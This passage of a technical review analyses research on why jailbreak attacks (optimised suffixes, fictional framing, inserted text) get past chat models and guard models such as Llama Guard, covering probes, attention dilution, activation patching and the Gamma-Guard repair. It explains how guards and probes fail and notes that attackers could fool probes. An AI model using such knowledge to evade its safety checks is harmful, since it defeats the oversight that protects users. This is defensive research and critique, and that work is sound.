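The failures against readable framing count against the theory behind the defence. With the defence on, 100% of the attacked states lay inside the ball around the harmful prompts, whatever the attack. If being inside the ball were enough to cause refusal, the model should have refused nearly all of these prompts, but most of those with readable framing still succeeded. The formula pulls every state towards the average, so it probably moves harmless prompts inwards too, yet the model still answered ordinary questions. Limiting extreme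 coordinates evidently disrupts something that inserted text depends on, but the state's position relative to the harmful cluster does not explain the result.

### Why studies disagree about the layers

According to Gao and colleagues, earlier studies disagreed about whether attacks take effect in the early, middle or late layers. One study tested whether a model's internal states under attack resembled its states for harmless prompts, another examined the words that each layer's states decode to, and a third measured the strength of a safety pattern. Their conclusions need not conflict, because an attack could shift the state in an early layer but change the decoded words only in a late one.

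*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then applied them to prompts from seven kinds of attack on five Llama and Vicuna models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probes were about 99% accurate on held-out plain prompts from around layer 10 onwards. They labelled most attack prompts safe in roughly the first 10 layers. They continued to label prompts rewritten by fixed rules safe up to the last layer, but labelled some prompts from automatic search or a second language model harmful near the end.

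The early "safe" readings are the weakest part of this evidence because they come from layers where the probes have not yet reached their full accuracy. A probe trained only on plain prompts may also label an unusual text safe because the text lacks the surface features of a plain harmful request. The return of the harmful reading in later layers is more informative because it suggests that the layers in between can recover evidence of harm after an early shift.

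He and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that promote refusal. For every attention head, one of the parallel attention operations within a layer, they calculated how much its output raised the score of an apologetic word relative to an affirmative one. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusals and one in layer 26 most to affirmative answers. Almost all the important parts were at about layer 20 or later. The calculation measures only what a part adds directly to the output scores. An early layer that detects harm and passes that information on would score close to zero, so the result does not show where the model detects harm.

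The same measurements show that attacks can succeed in different ways. He and colleagues scaled each head's activity so that 1 was the refusal head's level on plain harmful prompts and the affirmative head's level on harmless prompts. Under an attack that nests the request in a fictional scene, the refusal head fell to 0.10 and the affirmative head rose to 1.00. Under an optimised suffix, the refusal head stayed at 1.00 while the affirmative head rose from about zero to 0.98, so the refusal signal was still present but a signal for compliance competed with it. Their summary that every attack suppresses the refusal signal therefore does not fit their figures for Llama 2.

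The second conference paper, *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* by Liu, He and colleagues, makes that kind of competition its central explanation. They trained a small probe at every layer of seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and report accuracies of up to 99% in the intermediate layers. In their account, evidence of harm often emerges in those layers, but later layers weaken or override it because training has also taught the model to complete tasks. They treat the probes as a measure of separability and do not claim that the model uses the same features when it generates an answer. Their explanation depends on a conflict between refusing and following instructions. A guard model should not have this conflict, although Young found that some guards occasionally answer the user's request.

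Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, studied behaviour at different depths by adding early exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of two Llama models. Each exit consists of one additional transformer block and a normalisation step, followed by the model's usual output matrix. They trained the exits to imitate the full model without changing the original weights, then optimised suffixes against each exit separately, using 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks.

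For Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded on 4% of HarmBench requests at exit 15, 12% at exits 18 and 21, and 28% with the full model. On AdvBench, its success rate rose from 2% at exit 15 to 28% with the full model. Llama 2 7B was already vulnerable at exit 15, and its rates were only slightly higher with the full model, rising from 36% to 44% on HarmBench and from 46% to 54% on AdvBench. With 50 requests, the difference between 36% and 44% is four requests, which could easily be chance. Llama 3's rise from two successes to 14 on HarmBench is too large to dismiss as chance.

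This doesn't show that the last layers of Llama 3 introduce the fault. Exit 15 is a much weaker model. It scores 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 62% for the full model and 25% for guessing. An attack may fail there because the exit can't produce a useful harmful answer. Each exit also had its own suffixes, so the experiment doesn't follow one attack through the layers. Running a single set of successful suffixes through all the exits would come closer to that. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe their findings as associative.

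The difference between the two models still matters for guards. Inan and colleagues built the original Llama Guard from Llama 2, while Llama Guard 3 is built from the Llama 3 family. If these base models differ in how vulnerability builds up with depth, successive versions of Llama Guard may differ too, and their decoded verdicts may not all separate in the late layers.

### A harm signal that rises with depth

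In Mohammad and Bayazıt's data, attacked prompts move further along the harm direction as they pass through the layers, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' conclusion. Their detector, HERALD, uses a separate harm direction v_l for each layer and computes p_l, the cosine similarity between that direction and the last-token state.

In Llama 3.1 8B, p_l stays close to zero in about the first eight layers for harmful prompts, then rises steadily to 0.4 or more near the end. For harmless prompts, it stays near zero on average. HERALD reduces this curve to seven numbers, including its final value, its average, the share of steps on which it rises, and the first layer at which it crosses a threshold. A tiny neural network turns these numbers into a label.

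Mohammad and Bayazıt trained the detector on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, and compared it with four guard models. They claim that it beats every guard on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, whichever of four chat models supplies the hidden states. In their results, it does so only with OLMo2. The scores below are F1, and the averages are calculated from the paper's separate results for eight benchmarks.

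| Detector | WildJailbreak | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2 7B | 98.4 | 89.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 96.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| HERALD on Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 86.3 |
| HERALD on Mistral 7B | 94.3 | 86.3 |
| HERALD on Qwen3 8B | 92.1 | 84.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 66.1 | 78.0 |
| MD-Judge | 58.3 | 71.4 |

The paper reports an average of 87.8 for Llama Guard 3, but the guard's eight scores average 90.3, which is higher than HERALD's average on any of the chat models. The training data and WildJailbreak also share a source. On 412 prompts chosen to differ from the training data, HERALD on OLMo2 scored 95.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 94.8, so HERALD's lead shrank from 2.0 points to 0.9. Llama Guard 3 scored high here but failed almost completely in the tests by Lv and colleagues, presumably because nobody chose these prompts for their effect on this guard.

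The detector gains only a little from the shape of the curve beyond its endpoint. On OLMo2, it averaged 87.8 with the final value p_L alone and 89.3 with all seven numbers. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the learned directions with random ones, the average fell only to between 77 and 80, whereas guessing on balanced classes would give about 50. The harm direction therefore helps by about nine points, which they see as proof that it matters. Most of the detector's advantage over guessing remains without it, so the curves must also contain other differences between harmful and harmless prompts, possibly including length or style.

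Another result conflicts with their explanation of the rise. They suggest that the intent of an attacked prompt is hidden at first and that the model uncovers it layer by layer. If so, the harm signal should appear later in attacked prompts than in direct harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B it appears earlier, at layer 7 on average, compared with layer 14 for direct requests, and the order is the same in OLMo2. This may be because the detector partly recognises the style of an attack, which may be visible in the early layers. The harmless adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it.

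Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested whether the model uses the harm direction. They took 200 adversarial prompts that the model would normally refuse and removed the component along v_l from the hidden state at the layer where the curve rises most steeply, typically between layers 14 and 18. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 93% to 58.5% in OLMo2. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered refusals by at most 6.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the middle layers contribute to refusals, though a control that removed a random direction of similar weight at the same layer would have made the evidence stronger.

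How the studies chose their prompts could explain much of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues, who kept only attacks that had succeeded. Mohammad and Bayazıt included any prompt with a harmful label, and the model refused more than nine in ten of the prompts in their removal test. The harm signal could rise in prompts the model refuses and still be weaker in those that get through.

The two measures can also give different results for the same prompt. Suppose harmless states centre on (0, 0) and plain harmful states on (4, 0), with a ball of radius 2 around the harmful centre. An attacked state at (4, 6) lies well outside the ball but as far along the first axis, the harm direction, as a typical harmful prompt. Its cosine with that direction is 0.55, far above the harmless average of about zero. Gao and colleagues would count this state as having left the harmful region, but HERALD would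 probably detect it.

The training data also matter. He and colleagues trained their probes on plain prompts and found that most attacked prompts looked safe in the early layers. WildGuardMix includes attacked prompts, so the directions in HERALD can adapt to them. To test whether the results conflict, researchers would need to sort the same prompts by whether the attack succeeded, run them through one model, and apply directions trained with and without attacked prompts.

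### Attention to the harmful request

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how far attacks draw attention away from a harmful request. For each attention head, they added up the weights that the last position gives to the tokens of the request, and divided this sum by its value without any added text:

attention rate = (weight on the request with the attack) / (weight on the request alone)

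One study optimised a 60-token suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests on four chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the optimisation to about 0.3 at the end. The other three models showed the same pattern.

The starting value provides a control that the attention maps of Llama Guard lack. The suffix had the same number of tokens at the start and at the end, so its length cannot explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Adding 60 tokens took about a fifth of the attention in the median head, and the choice of tokens accounted for the rest of the loss. Mohammad and Bayazıt's tests also suggest that ordinary padding has a limited effect. When they added 200 harmless tokens to attacked prompts, HERALD's score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86.3 to 81.5.

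Hu and colleagues had no step-by-step record of the optimisation for attacks that build readable text around the request or put many examples before it, so they replaced between 0% and 100% of the added text with the letter "x". The more of the added text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. This comparison is weaker, because meaningful text may draw more attention than a row of identical letters even when it has no adversarial effect. Ordinary prose of the same length would have been a better control.

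Hu and colleagues then tried to restore the lost attention by making the weights more unequal. They divide the attention scores s_i of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1, so that each weight is proportional to

e^(s_i / T)

and leave the total weight on the prompt unchanged. In the earlier example of attention dilution, a decisive token with a score of 4 kept a weight of only 0.22 after an attack added 20 tokens with a score of 2. A temperature of 0.5 doubles all the scores and raises this weight to 0.72. But if the attack adds one token with a score of 5 instead, the same change reduces the decisive token's weight from 0.22 to 0.12. Slight sharpening raises the weight of every token whose score is above the attention-weighted average, but strong sharpening moves nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring token, which may be one of the added ones.

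They tested the remedy on prompts that had succeeded against the undefended models. On average, 51% still succeeded, ranging from 28% for Gemma 2 to 75% for Mistral 7B. On ordinary prompts, the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. The remedy added no computing time. Lower temperatures stopped more attacks but reduced the quality of answers further. The partial success fits the idea that lost attention contributes to some attacks, but the remedy affects every token in the prompt and could disrupt an attack in other ways.

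A median over all heads also gives little information about the few that may decide the output. He and colleagues found that the refusal head of Llama 2 stayed fully active under an optimised suffix, so evidence of harm had apparently reached it. However, they studied a different model from Hu and colleagues, who did not report whether the heads that lost attention were the ones that promote refusals.

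Hu and colleagues expect attention sharpening to protect a chat model even when attention concentrates on the wrong tokens. If the model attends mostly to the added text, it may attend too little to the harmful request to answer it. A guard model would not be protected in this way, because it would probably label the input "safe" if it attended too little to the request.

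## When the model holds the answer but the verdict is wrong

When a guard model mislabels an attacked text, the last-token state may lack evidence of harm, or it may contain that evidence in a form that the output step does not use. The late change of verdict in Llama Guard is compatible with both explanations.

### How a probe tests for lost information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability of harm:

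p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u · h + c)))

Training sets the probe's direction u and constant c from labelled texts. The unsafe margin also depends on how far the state extends along one direction, the read-out vector. If a probe separates harmful from harmless texts but the margin does not, the state contains information about harm along a direction that the output step does not use.

To study an attack, researchers can train the probe on clean inputs and apply it to attacked inputs that the guard wrongly labelled safe. A "harmful" result is convincing only if the probe does not also label similarly altered harmless texts as harmful. A failure to detect harm is harder to interpret because the attack may have removed the evidence or moved it to another direction, which a second probe trained on attacked inputs might find.

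A successful probe shows only that the information is available, because the guard may never use the direction the probe found. The probe may also have picked up surface features, as the probes for encoded texts in Llama Guard 3 apparently did. Researchers keep probes simple because a large network trained on the states of all the request's tokens could itself determine whether the request is harmful, and its success would reveal little about the guard.

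### Two records that differ in one tool description

*Agent Safety From Within* uses records of AI agents at work to compare what guards output with what their hidden states contain. It separates harmful content, which is visible in a request or an answer, from unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits the rest of the record. For example, an agent may pay the right vendor the right amount when the user had only authorised a review of the invoice.

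The researchers built matched pairs to isolate each kind. For unsafe tool use, they took 180 pairs from the benchmark TraceSafe. The two records in each pair have the same messages and final action and differ only in the schema, or description, of the tool that the agent calls. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's password. The parameters in the safe version's schema are named "username" and "password" and have descriptions, while those in the unsafe version are named "u" and "p" and have none.

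The 258 pairs for harmful content come from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated agent sessions. Both records in a pair have the same scenario and tools, but the agent produces harmful content in only one. The texts in these pairs can't be identical, but their lengths are close, with a median ratio of 1.01.

For each pair, the researchers checked whether the unsafe record received the higher score. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. Because this measure needs no threshold, a guard that labels both records "safe" in every pair can still reach 1.0 if its unsafe margin is even slightly higher for the unsafe record each time.

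The study tested Llama Guard 3 8B, Qwen3Guard-4B and AgentDoG-4B, a guard for agent records. The rank accuracy of all three models' margins was above 0.7 on harmful content but at or below chance on unsafe tool use.

The researchers then looked for the same distinction in the last-token states. At each layer, they estimated a harm direction from the class averages of some pairs and tested it on the other pairs. For unsafe tool use, rank accuracy reached 0.94 inside the guards and 0.98 inside the general models from the same families. Accuracy peaked in intermediate layers and declined towards the final layer.

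To test whether the direction merely detected a damaged schema, the researchers made the same change to a tool the agent never called, matched for schema length and position in the list. In the general model Qwen3-4B, rank accuracy was 0.981 when the change affected the called tool and 0.544 when it affected the unused one. When the two edited versions were compared directly, the one with damage to the called tool scored higher in 95.6% of pairs. The last-token state must therefore combine information about the schema and the agent's action.

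Geometry may help explain why the guards' outputs miss this distinction. In all three guards, the read-out vector is clearly aligned with the direction for harmful content, but its cosine with the direction for unsafe tool use is close to that expected for random directions. The researchers describe this pattern but do not claim to have shown that it causes the error.

These pairs are not adversarial attacks. Nobody chose the edits to lower a guard's score, and each edit is meant to change the correct label, which an adversarial change would preserve. The labels are also open to dispute. The agents did not run again after the edits, so "unsafe" refers to a hazard that TraceSafe assigns, not an observed accident. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard were built to apply content policies, which give little reason to block a login because of a badly described parameter. Their training may never have linked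 this information to the label "unsafe". A guard that misses an attacked request has usually learned the relevant category of harm, so its failure may have a different cause.

### Separate directions for separate harms

In most layers of the general models, the directions for the two kinds of harm are nearly perpendicular (cosine close to zero). Two badly estimated directions could also look perpendicular, so the researchers split the pairs for each harm into halves and estimated a direction from each half. The two estimates for each harm were similar, with cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the guards, a direction estimated from one kind of harm also ranked pairs of the other kind less accurately.

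However, the pairs come from different benchmarks, and the tool-use pairs cover only one narrow defect. The study therefore includes a second comparison within a single benchmark, ATBench. The researchers first removed the direction that separates all unsafe records from harmless ones, then trained a separate readout for each kind of harm. Each readout had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind of harm it was trained on, but only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other kind. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance.

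That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. If the removed direction was the difference between the averages, as in the rest of the analysis, the two groups' remaining shifts must point in opposite directions, even if their original shifts were almost parallel. Suppose two equally large groups differ from the harmless records by (4, 1) and (4, 0.2), which have a cosine of 0.98. Their average is (4, 0.6). Removing the component along this average leaves remainders of equal length and opposite sign, so a readout for one group would rank the other backwards. The agreement between halves is better evidence that the directions differ, at least for the harms in the matched pairs.

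### From a direction to a working detector

The study's detector, TACIT, classifies an agent's record from a model's hidden states without generating a verdict. Its simplest version is a linear probe at one layer, with 5,121 trainable parameters on Qwen3-4B. A multi-layer version selects the most informative coordinates from many layers and combines them. This test applies TACIT to general models, not guard models, so its scores do not show what guard models represent.

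The researchers trained TACIT on parts of six benchmarks and tested it on the remaining parts. They also tested it on each benchmark after training only on the other five. The table gives the average macro-F1, which counts the safe and unsafe classes equally and has a maximum of 100. None of the guards received this training.

| Detector | Familiar benchmarks | Benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
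| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT multi-layer on Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT multi-layer on Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The best guard scores 62.3, while the readouts on Qwen3-4B score 80.7 to 86.2. Training data explain much more of this gap than badly chosen thresholds do. Tuning a threshold for each guard and benchmark raised AgentDoG only to 65.5. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on the same records as the readouts, with an ordinary "safe" or "unsafe" output, reached 84.2, which is higher than the simple probe and only 2 points below the multi-layer readout. The output step can evidently use most of the information in the readouts once training has linked it to the label.

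On benchmarks left out of training, the best readout leads the best guard by 4.6 points, 65.7 to 61.1, and the simple probe on Llama falls below AgentDoG. The problem is clearest on TraceSafe, where the multi-layer readout on Qwen3-4B scored 86.5 after training on similar records but 48.3, about chance, without them. A direction ranked 98% of TraceSafe's matched pairs correctly, so the information was available in the states, but a readout trained on other kinds of harm did not extract it.

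Probe scores also fall only slightly by the last layer. In validation tests on Qwen3-4B, a linear probe scored 80.9 at layer 22 and 79.0 at the final layer. Most of the information a probe can use is therefore still present when the model produces its output.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A guard can also lose its ability to separate harmful from harmless texts when its weights change. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, to imitate a company adapting a guard to its own field. They then compared the last-token states of harmful and harmless prompts at the final layer. The table reports the separation between them as a Fisher score.

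| Guard | Separation score | Distance between averages | Measured refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 | 85% → 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 5% → 15% |
| WildGuard | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 | 35% → 5% |

On the face of it, Granite Guardian lost the information, while WildGuard kept it but stopped using it. Hossain and colleagues interpret WildGuard this way and suggest that fine-tuning disrupted the step that turns its internal states into a verdict. WildGuard's class averages moved 28% closer together, but its separation score still rose because the spread within the classes shrank by about 31%.

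Granite Guardian's zeros could come from a numerical fault that set its hidden states to zero. A model that still processes different prompts would rarely give both groups exactly the same average. Such a fault would also explain why, after fine-tuning, the guard's states had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the original ones and all its outputs were incoherent or off-topic. The guard had stopped working, but the figures don't show that fine-tuning selectively erased its knowledge of harm.

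The measurement of behaviour is weaker still, because it only counts refusal keywords in the outputs for 20 prompts. A correct "unsafe" verdict contains no refusal, and 90% of the unmodified Llama Guard's outputs counted as ambiguous. The drop in WildGuard's refusals could therefore reflect different phrasing rather than different labels. In a separate test on four benchmarks, the success rate of attacks on WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. This is better evidence that WildGuard's behaviour changed, but it still doesn't measure how many verdicts were wrong.

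The researchers calculated the separation scores from 40 harmless prompts, made by repeating 20 factual questions, and 40 harmful prompts, which included 38 different requests. Repeating the questions adds no evidence about how much harmless texts vary. Since the harmless prompts were all factual questions, the score may also measure the difference between a question and an instruction. Llama Guard's results also do not fit the paper's general claim that separation predicts behaviour, since its separation fell while its measured refusals rose.

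### Recognising an attack without recognising harm

A probe can detect attacked texts almost perfectly and still provide little information about harm. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on the last-token states of three 7-billion-parameter chat models. The 94,320 prompts included harmless instructions, plain harmful requests and prompts from nine attack methods. Each classifier was a support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary between the classes.

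At the paper's layer 0, the classifiers detected 100% of the prompts from eight of the nine methods in all three models. For the ninth method, a mixture of simpler tricks, they detected 86% to 88%. They detected about 50% to 53% of plain harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark at layer 0, and this rate rose steadily through the early layers.

| Layer | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
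| 0 | 53.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| 16 | 99.5% | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 88.5% | 98.5% |

At layer 0, the classifiers do far better on attacked prompts than on plain requests, even though plain requests state the harm openly. They have therefore probably learned the surface features of the attack methods, such as an unusual string of tokens or a long fictional frame, rather than how to recognise harm. These features were easy to learn because the training data contained prompts from all nine methods. The information needed to recognise a plain harmful request becomes available only over the next 10 to 16 layers.

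The suffix attack gives more direct evidence. The suffixes in this test almost never worked, with success rates on HarmBench of 0% against Llama 2 and Vicuna and 0.5% against Mistral. The classifiers still detected all of these prompts at layer 0, so they had identified the suffix even though it had not changed the model's behaviour as the attacker wanted.

In Mia and colleagues' algorithm, layer 0 is the output of the first transformer layer, not the embedding layer. By that point, attention has already brought information from the whole prompt to the last position, so their results do not show that embeddings alone reveal an attack. They do show how early in the model attacked and clean inputs can separate for reasons unrelated to harm. Such reasons may also explain the separate clusters in the Llama Guard plots.

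The accuracy tables cover only malicious prompts, so they don't measure false alarms. The most useful control would apply the same suffixes and fictional frames to harmless requests. If the classifiers labelled these malicious too, they would be detecting the attacks rather than the harm. An operator might still want such a classifier, but it could not show whether the guard's internal representation of an attacked request still contained evidence of harm.

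### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes are most useful if they work on texts from new sources. Sim and Park tested this with nine general models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. When the training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, the best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941. When they left the tested benchmark out of training, the average fell to 0.842. Scores then ranged from 0.975 on XSTest to 0.751 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot.

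An average like this can hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates that operators need. Sim and Park's detector combines several kinds of readout from all layers. On familiar benchmarks, it caught 75% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the three hardest benchmarks were left out of training, it caught only 29% of their harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. A simpler version, which used only the distances to the average harmful and harmless states, caught 37.5%.

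A probe built from class averages does better on the hardest benchmarks than one fitted to the labels because it fits the training data less closely. Sim and Park measured how far apart the classes were along each probe's direction in the late layers, relative to their spread. On the three hardest benchmarks, the fitted probe kept 31% of the separation it had on the training benchmarks, while the class-average probe kept about 95%. The fitted probe had started with much more separation, so the two ended up close together. A fitted probe that fails on an attacked text may therefore have relied on features specific to its training data, even if evidence of harm is still present.

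*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares probes with models that read only the text. The task was to detect harmful responses written by Qwen2.5-32B, a general chat model. The four probes used that model's hidden states at layer 48 and had AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982. The text-only models scored higher, with 0.996 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B and 0.995 for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on data similar to the probes' training data.

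The probes' thresholds were also less reliable. Guan and colleagues set each threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on a separate calibration set. On the test set, the probes had false alarm rates between 10.4% and 19.0%, compared with 5.6% and 6.2% for the two text models. A high AUROC does not prevent this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the threshold falls.

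Probes are also practical because they add almost no computation if the chat model has already computed its hidden states, whereas a separate guard has to process the text again. In the same comparison, a probe that averaged the states over a moving window flagged 91.3% of harmful responses and only 1.7% of safe ones while they were still being generated. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 94.8% of harmful responses and 5.8% of safe ones. It also reacted sooner, typically after 3.4% of the response, compared with 14.3% for the probe. On complete agent records, TACIT took 40 milliseconds per record, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard-4B, mainly because TACIT generates no text.

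Internal readouts are therefore a reasonable addition to a guard when suitable training data exist and speed matters, but the evidence does not support treating them as more truthful than the verdict. HERALD, the detector built on chat models' harm directions, kept much of its accuracy when it used random directions instead. In one of TACIT's test cases, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them without permission. TACIT gave the record an unsafe probability of 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything. The final label was correct, but the early score must have come from the subject of the request.

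Attackers may also target the probe. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers obscured the internal signals that probes depend on. The prompts in GUARD-SLM targeted chat models, and TACIT leaves attacks on agent records to future work, so neither paper shows how a probe would perform against an attacker who searched for wording that fools both the probe and the guard's verdict.

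## What repairs and other interventions show about the cause

A probe can find evidence of harm that does not affect the verdict. Plots, attention maps and decoded layers have the same limitation, because an adversarial change alters many internal quantities at once and most of them may not affect the output. To find out which ones do, researchers have to keep the input fixed, change one internal component and check whether the verdict changes.

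### Changing one component at a time

The usual method is activation patching, which the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) ranks as the gold standard for tracing causes. A researcher runs the clean and the attacked input and saves the hidden states of both, then runs the attacked input again with some of its states replaced by those from the clean run. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also mixes the two states in different proportions:

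h̃ = (1 − s) h_attacked + s h_clean

At s = 1, the clean state completely replaces the attacked one. If the output then returns to "unsafe", the difference between the two states was enough to change the verdict.

Some patches restore the clean verdict whatever caused the failure. If both texts have the same number of tokens and we replace the states at every position after some layer with those from the clean run, the later layers receive the same input as in the clean run and produce the same verdict. Replacing the last-token state after the final layer also always restores the clean verdict. To distinguish between explanations, a patch has to cover only some positions or components.

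Researchers can also remove a component, for instance by setting its output to zero. This may push the hidden states outside their normal range and cause unrelated damage, so *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) replaces the output with its average over harmless prompts. Intervening on random components provides a control. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), setting a suspected safety circuit in a small chat model to zero lowered refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while rescaling a random circuit kept them within about 8 points of their average.

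A repair is weaker evidence of where a fault lies than other interventions are, because training selects repairs that work, wherever in the model they act. Suppose a guard model gives a clean text an unsafe margin of 4, and an attack makes layer 20 subtract 6, leaving −2 and a "safe" verdict. Adding 5 would restore the "unsafe" verdict, and training could do this through new embeddings, a change in layer 10 or a different output threshold, without changing layer 20.

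Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimised edits at random locations in a language model can work as well as retraining the whole model. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a successful edit does not by itself show that the edited component was necessary or the best place to edit. A repair is good evidence of where a failure originates only if an equally trained repair elsewhere does much worse.

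### How the Gamma-Guard adapter works

Lv and colleagues kept Llama Guard's original weights fixed and added small trainable parts. The main one, an adapter, comes straight after the embedding layer and turns each token's embedding x into

x + γΔ(x), with Δ(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

W₁ compresses the 4,096 numbers of the embedding into 512, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to 4,096. The adapter scales this correction by the number γ and adds it to the original embedding. W₁, W₂ and γ contain about 4.2 million trainable numbers, or roughly 0.05% of an 8-billion-parameter guard.

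At the start of training, W₂ is zero and γ is zero or nearly zero, so the adapter leaves the embeddings unchanged. If both started at exactly zero, the adapter would never learn anything on its own, because the gradient for γ is proportional to Δ(x), which is zero as long as W₂ is zero, and the gradient for W₂ is proportional to γ. Lv and colleagues give a tiny random value for γ as an alternative, which solves this problem.

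The second part corrects attention in selected layers by adding a matrix M to the attention scores:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + M), with M = tanh(W_m h)

Here h is a set of features from the adapter and W_m is another trainable matrix. Every entry of M lies between −1 and 1, so the correction can change the ratio between two tokens' weights by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. In the earlier example of attention dilution, 20 added tokens with a score of 2 reduced the decisive token's weight from 0.52 to 0.22. The largest possible correction, which raises the decisive token's score by 1 and lowers all the others by 1, would increase that weight to 0.67, more than reversing the dilution. However, the matrix dimensions printed in the paper are inconsistent, and only one way of fixing them lets M depend on the content of the token that receives the attention. Without that dependence, the correction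 could not identify adversarial tokens by their content.

The third part is a low-pass filter on the hidden states of the first few layers. It treats each coordinate as a signal along the text and removes the fastest variations, where Lv and colleagues expect the adversarial noise to be. But a change at a single position contributes equally to all frequencies, whether it comes from an adversarial substitute or from the word that reveals the harm. A filter that kept a quarter of the frequencies would halve the magnitude of either change and spread the rest over other positions. Lv and colleagues do not specify the cutoff or the number of filtered layers, and they report no test without the filter.

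They trained these parts on 300 clean and 300 attacked examples, which covered all three classes of attack. The loss compares the output probabilities of the repaired guard with those of the original guard at the last token:

L = KL(repaired ‖ original) + λγ²

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Lv and colleagues do not specify which text the original guard receives. It presumably receives the clean version, because if it received the same attacked text as the repaired guard, its wrong verdict would be the target and the divergence would be zero without any repair. Using the clean version would make the method similar to the paraphrase-consistency training of Pinneri and Louizos.

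The penalty λγ² is supposed to prevent overcorrection, but it has little effect, because halving γ and doubling W₂ reduces the penalty without changing the embedding correction.

### What the repair achieved

With the full repair, Llama Guard 3's average robust accuracy rose from 2.8% to 94.2% on BeaverTails, from 2.0% to 92.3% on XSTest and from 22.2% to 86.8% on AdvBench. Clean accuracy fell from 100% to 92% on all three datasets. Lv and colleagues also repaired Llama Guard 2, which reached 95.1% on BeaverTails, 84.4% on XSTest and 77.8% on AdvBench, with a clean accuracy of 94%. These averages are calculated from the scores for each attack method because the paper's text attaches the 84.4% and 77.8% figures to the wrong datasets.

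The scores on AdvBench suggest that the repair does more than undo the effect of an attack. The repaired Llama Guard 3 flagged 92% of the harmful requests in their original form and all 200 of the versions with inserted text, across both insertion methods. If the adapter only cancelled the insertion, the guard should have missed some of those too. It probably learned to treat inserted text as a sign of harm. Results on harmless requests with the same kinds of insertion would show how many false alarms this causes, but Lv and colleagues don't report them separately.

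The training and test texts came from the same three datasets and the same classes of attack, and it is unclear whether the researchers kept the training texts out of the test. They also report no adaptive test, in which the attacked inputs are chosen to defeat the repaired guard. The high scores therefore show that the repair works on familiar attacks, but an attacker who knew about the repair might still find others that succeed.

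The most useful evidence about the cause comes from an ablation, which compares versions of the repair with some parts left out. The table gives average accuracy on BeaverTails, calculated from the paper's scores for two insertion methods and three word-substitution methods.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Attacked inputs | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6% | 100% |
| Embedding adapter only | 66% | 94% |
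| Adapter and attention correction every 15 layers | 92% | 90% |
| Adapter and attention correction every 10 layers | 92% | 90% |
| Adapter and attention correction every 5 layers | 97% | 92% |
| Adapter and attention correction in every layer | 96% | 90% |

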